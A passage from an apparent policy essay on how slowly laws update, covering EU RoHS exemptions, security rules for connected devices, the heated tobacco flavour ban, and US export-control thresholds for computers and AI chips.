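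The new exemption was due to expire on 31 October 2019, and the first request to amend it arrived a month before the exemption appeared in the Official Journal. The consultants finished a study in November 2020, and by November 2022 they had to write another to update it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1416* (2024) ended the general exemption for displays on 21 November 2025. A narrower one, for quantum dots placed directly on the LED chip, runs until the end of 2027 because some very small displays still have no reliable alternative.

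If Parliament had let the 2015 act through, both exemptions would have expired by June 2018 unless someone had applied to renew them. Someone almost certainly would have, so the veto probably did not prolong the use of cadmium in displays, and it does not seem to have shortened it either.

| Change | Publicly visible | Answer adopted | Answer applied | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about phthalates in electronics | June 2011 (RoHS Directive) | March 2015 | July 2019; July 2021 for medical devices and instruments | 8 to 10 years |
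| Mercury-free lamps | 2016 (Commission assessments) | December 2021 | February and August 2023 | About 7 years |
| Cadmium-free quantum dot displays | Early 2015 | March 2024 | November 2025 | More than 10 years |

Counting from 2016 understates the Commission's delay on lamps, because shops had sold LED bulbs for years before then. In the phthalates case, unlike the other two, knowledge of the harm changed more than the technology did.

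### Do expiry dates work?

The best evidence for expiry dates comes from parts of the directive without them. The 2011 directive excluded solar panels installed by professionals, to avoid slowing the growth of renewable energy. Most panels now in use contain lead or cadmium above the directive's limits, but the exclusion has no end date, so the industry has never had to show that it still needs the exclusion. The European Commission's *Report on the review of the Directive* (2023) acknowledged that the exclusion had reduced the incentive to develop alternatives.

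The concentration limits in Annex II have no expiry date and have never changed. The RoHS Directive still allows 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of one group of flame retardants, while the EU's law on persistent pollutants sets a limit of 500. Without an expiry date, nobody has to act on the limits, whereas an exemption about to expire at least leads to an application, a study and, eventually, a decision.

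Expiry dates also put the burden of proof on the company that wants to use the substance. That makes sense, because the company knows far more about its products than the authorities do. If the authorities had to prove that lead could be replaced in every use, they would need expertise in hundreds of technologies.

In practice the burden is lighter than it looks. The European Commission found that many applications contained superficial or outdated information, and that some repeated arguments and time estimates from applications made many years before. Someone has to be able to contradict the applicant, and competitors who sell a substitute are best placed to do so. In the quantum dot case, Nanoco, which made cadmium-free dots, spoke out against the exemption. Such contributions are becoming rarer. The Commission's ten-week public consultation on lead in high-temperature solder drew seven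 responses on the exemption, and industry mostly supported renewal, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum.

It is also unclear how far the expiry dates themselves have reduced the use of hazardous substances. A study for the Commission estimated that restricted substances in electronics fell by roughly two thirds between 2003 and 2016, but that decline reflects the restrictions as a whole, as well as other laws. The Commission could not confirm that making companies justify their exemptions at regular intervals encourages them to find substitutes. It may encourage some, since a company that switches no longer has to prepare applications.

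The automatic extension weakens the system most. Once a company has applied in time, it benefits from delay, so even a weak application is worth making. This hurts competitors that have already invested in a substitute, because they must sell it against a cheaper or more familiar product that should have left the market. The European Commission itself described late decisions as a "de facto extension" that can harm such frontrunners.

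Without the extension, though, a hospital supplier could lose the right to sell a scanner because the Commission was late in deciding on a renewal. Parliament and the Council would then come under pressure to pass emergency postponements, as they did for medical devices. The mistake was to make the extension unlimited. A cap of, say, a year would still protect companies from ordinary delays and would give the Commission a reason to decide, but an understaffed Commission might approve doubtful renewals just to meet the deadline.

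The fixed grace period also causes problems. After a refusal, the Commission must allow between 12 and 18 months, even if nobody uses the substance any more. If a substitute will be ready in two and a half years, the grace period is too short, so the Commission has to grant a new exemption and let companies apply again, which adds another application to the queue.

### Moving the assessments to the European Chemicals Agency

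The Commission decided in 2023 not to revise the whole directive and proposed instead to transfer the technical assessments from consultants to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which already evaluates substances under REACH. Parliament approved the change by 477 votes to 93 in October 2025 (European Parliament, *Re-attribution of scientific and technical tasks to the European Chemicals Agency*, 2025). The resulting law, *Directive (EU) 2025/2456 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2025), will apply from 13 August 2027.

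Companies will then apply to ECHA, which must reject any application that is still incomplete after the time allowed for corrections. This should remove some superficial applications. Interested parties will have three months to submit information. ECHA's committee on socioeconomic analysis will assess whether the application meets the conditions, and for new exemptions its committee on risk will do so too. Their final opinions are due within 12 months of a complete application, and the Commission must decide within nine months of receiving them.

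That makes 21 months, but companies may still apply as late as 18 months before an exemption expires. In the sensor example, even if everyone met every deadline, an application that was complete on 1 July 2028 could be refused in April 2030, three months after the expiry date. The exemption would then last until at least April 2031. The old rules required a faster decision, but the Commission regularly missed that deadline, so a slower timetable would still be an improvement if the Commission kept to it.

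The new timetable may not be met. The consultants' study on high-temperature solder took from October 2020 to February 2022, and the Commission then needed more than three and a half years to turn the result into published law. The reform replaces the consultants but leaves that later stage with the Commission, which must still adopt a separate directive for each change. Exemptions also still remain valid until it decides. ECHA will have to publish at least parts of its committees' opinions, which may help, because competitors and campaigners could then point to a public finding that an exemption is no longer justified.

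The reform requires the Commission to consider reviewing Annex II at least every four years. ECHA will have 12 months to prepare a proposal to restrict a substance, and its committees will have up to 15 months after publication to give their opinions, with a possible extension. After that, the Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to add the substance to the list.

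## Powers held in reserve: connected devices and heated tobacco

Open-ended powers like the Commission's power to add substances to the RoHS list are common in EU law. Legislators often expect a problem without knowing when it will arise or which products will cause it. They can then write a reserve power into the law, which gives authority to deal with the problem later but sets no deadline for using it. The GDPR's apparently unused power over privacy icons is one example.

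A duty to act is stricter than a reserve power. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission. Nobody could win such a case over a reserve power, because it sets no deadline for the Commission to miss.

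Legislators can also attach a numerical trigger to a power, so that the Commission has to act only if a measurement, such as a product's sales, passes a figure written in the law.

In April 2014, Parliament and the Council adopted the Radio Equipment Directive, which contains a reserve power over the security of connected devices, and the Tobacco Products Directive, which contains a numerical trigger. Both directives began to apply in mid-2016, and a new product tested each of them.

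### Requirements without devices

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that use radio waves, from phones to baby monitors. It entered into force on 11 June 2014 and applied from 13 June 2016, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU* (2018). For a year after that, manufacturers could follow either the new rules or the old ones.

Every device must be safe, avoid electromagnetic interference and use the radio spectrum efficiently. Article 3(3) lists nine more requirements, including protecting personal data, preventing fraud, not harming networks and working with common chargers. Each of these applies only once the Commission specifies which classes of equipment it covers. Under the text reproduced by LawPlayer, a legal website, the Commission "shall be empowered to adopt delegated acts" to do this. The article doesn't specify when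 the Commission should act or what evidence it needs.

*Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) granted the power for five years from 11 June 2014, with automatic renewal unless the Parliament or the Council objected. The previous directive, from 1999, already included a privacy requirement that would apply only if the Commission activated it, which it never did. The Commission did activate the neighbouring requirement on access to emergency services, for avalanche beacons and ships' radios.

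### The doll that anyone could listen through

My Friend Cayla was a doll with a microphone and a Bluetooth link to a phone app, which searched the internet for answers to children's questions. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council warned that anyone nearby could connect to the doll without a password and use it to listen or talk to the child. In February 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll and told parents to destroy it.

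The German regulator needed less than three months because it applied an existing ban on listening devices disguised as everyday objects. That ban covered hidden microphones but not poor security in general, so it did not require the maker of a fitness tracker, for example, to encrypt the wearer's heart rate data.

Both warnings came before the directive's transition period ended, when the Commission already had the power to make privacy protection compulsory for toys. But the Commission was busy with more basic problems. Standards bodies were late in delivering many of the 187 technical standards that had to be updated for the new directive, and 14 member states had missed the deadline for writing it into national law. Most manufacturers also kept using the old rules until the last day, so national authorities learned little about how products performed under the new ones. The Commission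 gave this lack of data as its reason for not using a separate power to make companies register types of product that often broke the rules.

By November 2018 the European Commission had still not adopted a delegated act under Article 3(3). It adopted its first a month later, requiring smartphones to help emergency services locate callers. For connected dolls and smartwatches, the Commission planned to study the risks and costs. It was still recruiting an expert group on radio equipment and considered an impact assessment necessary before adopting any delegated act.

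The Commission can also leave a reserve power unused because it prefers another method, as it did with phone chargers. Manufacturers had agreed in 2009 to support one type of charger, and the Commission hoped to extend this voluntary approach, which it thought could adapt more easily to new technology. The agreement expired in 2014 and nothing satisfactory replaced it. The power in Article 3(3) was also narrow, covering the phone's socket but not the other end of the cable. In 2022 Parliament and the Council wrote a requirement for USB-C sockets into the directive themselves.

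### Three years to choose the devices

The Commission held a public consultation on device security in 2019. CECE's *Impact assessment paves the way for cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment* reports that construction machinery makers wanted better protection against cyberattacks but warned that a delegated act under this directive would cover only some products. The consultants who carried out the impact assessment study nevertheless favoured using the directive to require privacy and fraud protection.

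By March 2021 the Commission had a draft, which added the requirement not to harm networks. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the impact assessment had not explicitly covered this. It argued that a laptop maker would have to prevent the machine from ever sending malicious traffic, which even the best security software could not do. In August, DIGITALEUROPE added that cybersecurity is "a moving target", since people discover new weaknesses after a product goes on sale. The directive's other requirements, such as limits on transmission power, are much easier to measure once and for all.

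That objection is partly valid, because the directive mainly regulates products when they reach the market. But it supports adding a duty to supply updates, not leaving toys without passwords. Parliament and the Council had repeatedly called for stronger cybersecurity, as the European Commission noted in its explanatory memorandum. Neither could force the Commission to use the power.

The Commission adopted the act on 29 October 2021. Its announcement, the European Commission's *Commission strengthens cybersecurity of wireless devices and products* (2021), mentioned studies of toys that spy on children. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2022) activated three of the dormant requirements:

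| Requirement | Devices it covers |
|---|---|
| Not harming networks | Radio equipment that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device |
| Protecting personal data and privacy | The same equipment, as well as toys, childcare equipment and wearables with no internet connection, if they can process personal data |
| Protecting against fraud | Internet-connected radio equipment that lets people transfer money or virtual currency |

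Medical devices are exempt because their own laws deal with security, and cars and aircraft are exempt from the privacy and fraud requirements. The wording is technology-neutral and would cover Cayla whether or not the doll counted as connected to the internet. But the directive does not cover a security camera that connects only by cable, even if its software has the same flaws as a wireless camera's. Parltrack's *2021/2956(DEA) Radio equipment* records that the act also did not cover devices already on the market when it began to apply.

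### Waiting for standards

Companies were supposed to comply from 1 August 2024, 30 months after the act entered into force. A manufacturer can normally declare that its own product meets the directive, but for the Article 3(3) requirements it must involve a notified body (an outside assessor) if no harmonised standard exists or if it doesn't fully apply one. Without standards, makers of phones, watches, toys and routers would all have needed outside assessors at once.

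In August 2022, nine months after adopting the act, the European Commission asked the standards bodies to write the standards and gave them until 30 September 2023. In July 2023 it postponed the date of application by a year, to 1 August 2025, saying that the matters the standards had to address were "very complex".

The result was EN 18031, a standard in three parts, one for each requirement. The IoT Security Foundation's *European Union Radio Equipment Directive EU RED Executive Brief* (2025) notes that more than one part can apply to the same device. The Commission cited the standards in the Official Journal in January 2025, with restrictions. For instance, a manufacturer that let users use a device without a password could not rely on the standards alone and still needed a notified body.

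| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the Norwegian warning to the plan for a study | December 2016 to November 2018 | 23 months |
| Studies, consultation and drafting | November 2018 to October 2021 | 36 months |
| Objection period, publication and entry into force | October 2021 to February 2022 | 3 months |
| Time for companies and standards bodies | February 2022 to August 2024 | 30 months |
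| Postponement | August 2024 to August 2025 | 12 months |
| Total update lag | December 2016 to August 2025 | 8 years 8 months |

Parliament and the Council accounted for very little of this delay. The Commission took almost five years to adopt anything, although the directive already contained the requirements and it only had to choose the devices. If it had requested the standards as soon as it adopted the act, it might also have avoided most of the postponement.

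The 2022 act will apply only until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of products with digital elements, applies in full. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the 2022 act from that date because the new law covers the same requirements and also applies to products without a radio. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, so it will have taken five years and three months from proposal to full application. The 2022 act took about four and a half years from the March 2021 draft. The new law could build on the earlier work, but the reserve power still saved much less time than one would expect from bypassing the legislature.

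### A trigger made of percentages

The Tobacco Products Directive bans cigarettes and rolling tobacco with a noticeable flavour other than tobacco, such as fruit or menthol. It originally exempted other tobacco products because their users were mostly older people or small groups. Legislators had cigars and pipes in mind, and they wanted the exemption to end for any product that became popular, especially with the young.

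Article 2(28) calls this a "substantial change of circumstances". The definition, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *PJ Carroll & Company and Nicoventures Trading v. Ireland* (2025) quotes in full, has two alternative tests and a minimum:

- sales of the product category rise by at least 10% in at least five member states, or
- the share of under-25s who use it rises by at least five percentage points in at least five member states; and
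- in either case, the category makes up more than 2.5% of all tobacco sales in the EU.

If a Commission report finds that a category meets this definition, the Commission "shall adopt" a delegated act to withdraw the exemption. It must also stop member states from exempting the category from the picture warnings that cigarette packets carry.

The 10% test is easy to meet, since a new product selling a thousand packets in each of five countries needs to sell only a hundred more in each. The 2.5% minimum is harder to meet. Suppose a flavoured product has 0.4% of EU tobacco sales in its first year and doubles its share every year. It passes the 10% test in the second year, at 0.8%, but doesn't reach the minimum until the fourth, at 3.2%. A product could also attract a large share of teenagers in five small countries and never reach the minimum, which is odd in a law that focuses on young people.

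### Heated tobacco

Heated tobacco products warm a stick of tobacco without burning it, which produces a vapour containing nicotine. Philip Morris began selling its version, IQOS, in Italy in November 2014, six months into the directive's transition period. IQOS fell into the directive's category of "novel tobacco product", which covers any tobacco product that fits none of the listed types and reached the market after 19 May 2014. Such products had to follow the directive's general rules, but they also received the exemption meant for cigars and pipes, so menthol sticks for heating stayed on sale when menthol cigarettes disappeared from EU shops in May 2020.

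In May 2021, the European Commission wrote in *Application of Directive 2014/40/EU* that the criteria made the clause "very difficult to apply", but it had no power to act on the problem. No category had met the criteria, though heated tobacco came closest, with 2% of the market by value in 2019. In a 2020 survey, 7% of Europeans aged 15 to 24 had tried it and 2% were using it.

Seven months later, officials told national experts that heated tobacco had met the definition, according to TobaccoIntelligence's *European heated tobacco users about to lose taste with latest flavour prohibition*. The European Commission published its formal report on 15 June 2022, using sales from 2018 to 2020, so heated tobacco must have passed the 2.5% mark by the end of 2020. Two weeks later, it adopted *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/2100* (2022).

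The act reached the Council just before the summer holidays, and several governments asked for more time. The Council extended the objection period by two months, to 29 October. Two governments objected, far short of the qualified majority needed to block the act, according to the Council of the European Union's *Commission delegated directive (EU) of 29.6.2022 amending Directive 2014/40/EU* (2022). Parliament did not object. The act was the only delegated act under the directive in that five-year period, according to the European Commission's *Exercise of the power to adopt delegated acts* (2023).

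The flavour ban applied from 23 October 2023, almost nine years after IQOS went on sale in Italy. The Commission's rule on warnings covers heated tobacco only where a product counts as tobacco "for smoking", a weakness that comes from the directive. That classification depends on whether anything burns, and member states have classified the same kinds of product differently.

### The tobacco companies' challenge

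PJ Carroll and Nicoventures, two tobacco companies, challenged the Irish rules that carried out the ban, and Philip Morris joined them. The Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice in November 2023.

The companies argued that the Commission had exceeded its power by inventing a category. The directive defined products such as cigars and pipe tobacco, but not heated tobacco. In the companies' view, the Commission could withdraw the exemption only from categories that the legislators had defined, and regulating a new kind of product was a political choice for the legislators. They also pointed out that the directive required companies to notify authorities of novel products and the Commission to report on them, which suggested that the legislators wanted to wait before deciding how to regulate them. The Italian government agreed that the Commission had exceeded its power.

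The Court receives independent advice from an advocate general before ruling. In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 30 January 2025*, Emiliou (2025) conceded that these arguments had "some force" and that parts of the directive were ambiguous. But he found that the legislators had already made the political choices: to ban flavours in general, to exempt less popular products, and to end an exemption once a product became popular. He called applying the percentages "a rather mechanical exercise". If the Commission could not separate heated tobacco from other novel products, rising sales of one would end the exemption for all of them, a result he called absurd. He rejected the wait-and-see argument because the directive explicitly applied its rules to novel products from the start.

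The companies also objected that the Commission had counted sticks. A heated stick contains less tobacco than a cigarette, so heated tobacco would have had a smaller share of the market by weight. But the directive requires companies to report sales "in sticks or kilograms", so its drafters had left the choice of unit open.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the act on 26 June 2025. It held that the Commission had applied objective criteria and made no political choice of its own. The Court also held that the Commission had to define heated tobacco because the category of novel products is "necessarily open". It reasoned that the exemption depended on a product's popularity, especially among young people, and that counting units was a reasonable way to measure this.

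When the Commission announced the ban, the health commissioner, Stella Kyriakides, presented it as a step towards a "Tobacco Free Generation", in a statement quoted by Euronews (2022). Her wording made the ban sound like a political decision, but the court upheld the act because the Commission had not needed to make one.

### Nicotine pouches

Nicotine pouches are small bags that release nicotine when placed under the lip. They look and work much like snus, a moist tobacco that the EU bans everywhere except Sweden. But pouches contain no tobacco, so they fall outside the directive's definition of tobacco products, which covers only products that "consist, even partly, of tobacco".

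The numerical trigger can't apply to pouches, however many teenagers use them, because they are not a category of tobacco product and their sales don't count towards any percentage in the directive. The Commission can't extend the definition by delegated act either, since its power only allows it to withdraw exemptions, and products outside the directive have none. The Commission acknowledged the gap in 2021. Some governments have since acted alone, including Belgium, which banned the sale of pouches in October 2023, but only Parliament and the Council can bring pouches under the directive.

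The open category of novel products worked as intended for heated tobacco but excluded nicotine pouches, because the drafters defined it by tobacco. They foresaw that companies would invent new ways to consume tobacco, but not that companies would remove the tobacco and sell the nicotine. Had they defined the category by nicotine, the addictive ingredient, the Commission could at least have measured pouch sales against its trigger.

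### Did the trigger make action faster?

| | Connected toys | Heated tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly visible | December 2016 | November 2014 |
| Commission could act | June 2014 | By the end of 2020, when sales passed 2.5% |
| Delegated act adopted | October 2021 | June 2022 |
| Act applied | August 2025 | October 2023 |
| Update lag | 8 years 8 months | 8 years 11 months |

The two lags are almost equal, though their starting points differ somewhat. Toys had a known flaw in December 2016, while heated tobacco had only a few customers in November 2014. The flavour ban took less than three years if counted from the end of 2020, by which time the condition for it had certainly been met.

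The trigger delayed the Commission's action on heated tobacco but probably shortened the process that followed. The Commission could not act until heated tobacco passed the minimum. It then had to act, and it did not need to spend years comparing policy options because the directive already prescribed the response. For connected devices, the Commission was free to act throughout and spent almost three years on studies, consultation and drafting. Some of the difference is unrelated to triggers, because a company can obey a flavour ban by withdrawing a product, whereas makers of connected devices had to redesign theirs and wait for standards.

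There is stronger evidence that triggers make a decision easier to defend. The Court relied on the percentages when it rejected the claim that the Commission had made a political choice. Without them, the Commission would have had to justify on its own why it treated heated tobacco differently from cigars, which is much closer to the kind of judgement the Court reserves for legislators.

A lower minimum would have kept most of that legal protection with less delay. In the doubling example, a ban that applies three years after the product passes 2.5% takes effect when the product has about 26% of the market. With a minimum of 0.5%, the same procedure would start two years earlier, and the ban would take effect at a market share of about 6%.

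## Numerical thresholds under exponential growth: export controls on computers

The 2.5% minimum in the tobacco directive is a share of a market, so it keeps its meaning when the market grows. Many technology laws use an absolute number instead, such as a weight, a concentration or a count of operations per second. Absolute numbers are attractive because they are easy to check and hard to dispute. A manufacturer and a customs officer who both know a computer's specifications will agree on whether it exceeds a limit, but they could disagree about whether it is a "supercomputer".

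A fixed numerical threshold works best when the technology it covers changes slowly, and computers have changed very quickly. The United States has long required licences to export its fastest computers to certain countries, because they help to design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines and to break codes. From the early 1990s it had to keep changing the threshold that determined which computers were covered.

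### How growth undoes a fixed number

If performance doubles every T months and an update to the law takes L months, the old threshold is off by a factor of 2^(L/T) by the time the update takes effect. With a doubling time of 18 months and an update that takes 24, the factor is 2^(24/18), or about 2.5. A limit set at ten times the speed of an ordinary office computer would by then be only about four times the speed of a current one. If lawmakers choose the new threshold at the start of the procedure and don't allow for growth, it will be out of date by the same factor on the day it takes effect.

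| Doubling time | Error after 8 months (a quick delegated act) | Error after 24 months (a typical new law) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which a threshold is off after a given period, so fast growth makes thresholds much less accurate than moderate growth does. The same applies to thresholds on the training of AI models.

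Whether an export limit on computers should rise as computers get faster depends on its purpose. If a government wants to keep its rivals a fixed distance behind, the limit has to rise with the technology. If the limit marks the computing power needed to design a particular weapon, it should stay where it is, because faster computers don't make the weapon less dangerous. But the limit becomes harder to enforce as more shops sell machines that exceed it. American officials had both purposes in mind, and much of the argument over their limits came from confusing the two.

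### Seven increases in eight years

American regulators measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a computer's design without testing how fast it ran real programs. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the limit as 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994.

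In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy any computer without a licence, while sales to states such as Iran and North Korea were essentially prohibited. The third tier, which caused the most trouble, contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. It at first had separate limits for civilian and military buyers, which the table gives in MTOPS.

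| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions to the export-control threshold for computers between 1993 and January 2002. Together they raised it almost a thousandfold (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002).

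The government could move this quickly partly because it had promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, a commitment repeated in the Federal Register (2000). Its procedure was also easier than the European Commission's for delegated acts. American law exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from the usual notice and comment period, so the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) took effect the day it was published.

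### A six-month wait for Congress

Congress thought the limits were rising too easily. After the 1996 change, an IBM subsidiary illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and later paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. The act required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, even to a civilian buyer. If one of several agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

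The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, predicted in an interview for the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious". At the time, American companies exported only about two of the computers covered by the new law each week.

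Ordinary products reached the limit within two years. *Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* (Sanger, 1999) reported in June that the Commerce Department had concluded that exporters would have to notify it before shipping Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2 to China. Intel's chairman, Andrew Grove, expected the rules to cover $1,200 home computers by the end of the year. Apple then launched its Power Mac G4, which also exceeded the limit, and advertised it as a supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes the restriction as a ban, but exporters could still ship the computer to a civilian buyer in China if they gave notice and no agency objected.

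Clinton announced higher limits on 1 July 1999. The civilian licence limit rose on 3 August, but the 2,000 MTOPS figure for notifications and military buyers stayed in place until 23 January 2000 because the change had to wait 180 days for Congress. The full update took about seven months, counting from the warnings in June. If computer performance doubles every 18 months, a 180-day wait puts a threshold off by a factor of only about 1.3, so the delay was more a nuisance to companies than a serious failure of the system.

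Officials also reduced the effect of the wait by forecasting. According to *Export Controls*, Johnson's (2000) testimony for GAO, they based the new military limit on computers with four and eight Intel processors that they expected to be on sale in July 2000. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

Japan's rules had a similar problem. In April 2000 its trade ministry required permits to export the PlayStation 2, because parts of the console could help to guide missiles. The requirement covered shipments worth more than $472, so anyone taking two consoles abroad would have needed a permit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. Within days the ministry was simplifying the procedure (Hong 2000, *Loosened Controls*).

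### What were the limits based on?

The government took the 1996 limits largely from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study it had commissioned from Stanford University. The study examined which computers the government could realistically control. Its criteria included a computer's size and price, how many units had been sold, whether resellers sold it and how easily its owner could upgrade it. A large machine that the manufacturer installs and services is easy to track, but a small one that shops sell by the thousand is hard to track, especially after about two years, when the first owners start to replace theirs and the manufacturer no longer knows where the old ones are.

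On this basis the study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The government set the civilian limit at 7,000.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for giving no empirical evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. For example, the study had said that tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units, and had not estimated what tracking would cost. It also hadn't assessed how countries such as China could use the computers militarily, although the government had asked it to. The study's principal author replied that the necessary data did not exist. GAO found little sign that third-tier countries could easily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

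A second Stanford study made the logic of the limits clearer. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, held that controls make sense only if three premises are true:

- some important national security problems need high-performance computers;
- countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems; and
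- governments can effectively control the computers.

The third premise sets a floor for the limit, because a government gains nothing by restricting machines that anyone can buy. The first two set a ceiling, because a limit above the needs of every dangerous application protects nothing. If, for example, smugglers can easily obtain computers of up to 5,000 MTOPS, and the least demanding application worth protecting needs 8,000, any limit between those figures is defensible. But if the performance of easily available computers doubles every 18 months, the floor passes 8,000 in about a year. No limit can then protect that application, and the government can protect only those that need more power. The 1998 study concluded that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

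In practice the government gave little weight to military uses when it set the limits. In 2002, defence officials told GAO that the limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on the market and their ability to control exports, not on military uses. Yet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needed no more than that. A 2001 report from the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

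The evidence for the floor was weak too. In December 2001 the president told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which could reach about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server by May 2002. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, whose lobbying group had asked for the increase.

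The limit had also begun to rise much faster than the technology. Between August 1999 and March 2002 the civilian limit rose about 15-fold, while a doubling every 18 months would have justified a 3.3-fold increase. Much of the difference seems to come from a change in the kind of machine officials considered widely available, from computers with four or eight processors to servers with 32.

The State Department replied that such limits no longer worked, because a country could link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had made a similar point, calling the whole system ineffective because engineers had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. In 2002, however, GAO stressed that clusters were harder to operate, and cited a Defense Department analysis that found them inferior to single high-performance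 machines. Both points can be true, but they lead to different policies, because keeping the limit low is useful only to the extent that clusters are poor substitutes for single machines.

GAO criticised the justification for every increase from 1999 to 2002. It was right that the evidence was thin, but Congress had also asked for something nearly impossible. The Defense Department later said that listing every potential military use of a computer was impractical, because there were too many and they changed too quickly. The increases all went ahead even though the reports justifying them never met the legal standard.

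### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

Changing the unit took longer than changing the threshold. MTOPS had been designed for older machines, and by the late 1990s it overstated the power of ordinary computers. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for video and sound. These operations could double a computer's score without making it any better at simulating a nuclear explosion. MTOPS also understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit such simulations well.

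The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on long numbers, which scientific work requires. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and expresses it in weighted teraflops (trillions of calculations per second). A vector computer that can perform 2 trillion of these calculations a second scores 1.8 weighted teraflops, while an ordinary computer of the same speed scores 0.6. Under the new limit of 0.75, only the vector computer needs a licence.

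The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced the new unit on 24 April 2006. Experts had suggested alternatives to MTOPS since 1999, so the change took about seven years, compared with seven months for the 1999 increase. One reason for the delay was that the 1997 law named the old measure. In 2002 the commerce secretary told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the statute. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 by sending Congress a report, although the version of the law in the U.S. Code still refers to "composite theoretical performance", the formal name for the old measure.

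The United States also wanted agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2002 the United States had raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000. This time the group agreed on the formula and the limit in December 2005, before the United States changed its own rules.

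Although the new unit was better, the limit set in it was no better documented. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO reported that it could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they had considered. Since 2002 the government had attached extensive conditions to export licences for 29 computers, 28 of which would need no licence under the new limit.

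### AI chips designed to stay under the limit

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reached this score. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, since developers train large models on thousands of linked chips.

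Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could keep selling a chip to China even if it fell below only one of the thresholds. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same processing performance but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023.

The 1999 rules had become over-inclusive because home computers had grown fast enough to exceed the MTOPS limits without anyone intending it, whereas the 2022 rule was under-inclusive because Nvidia deliberately designed chips to fall below a limit. Changing the processing limit would have been a clumsy remedy, because the weakness was in the second test.

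The government announced new rules on 17 October 2023, and they took effect on 17 November, according to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The update lag was about a year, counted from the A800's appearance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the government dropped the link-speed test. A data centre chip that scored 4,800 now needed a licence whatever its link speed.

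The new rules also introduced performance density, a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Officials wanted to stop companies from buying many small chips in place of a few large ones, Export Compliance Daily reported. The threshold was a score of 1,600 combined with a density of 5.92, according to an article on Mondaq.

Suppose a manufacturer has a chip that scores 6,000 on an area of 1,000 square millimetres, and cuts the design in half to get under the limit of 4,800. Each half scores 3,000 on 500 square millimetres, so the density is still 6 and both halves need a licence. Cutting the design into quarters would avoid the licence requirement, because each would score only 1,500, but the customer would have to link four times as many chips.

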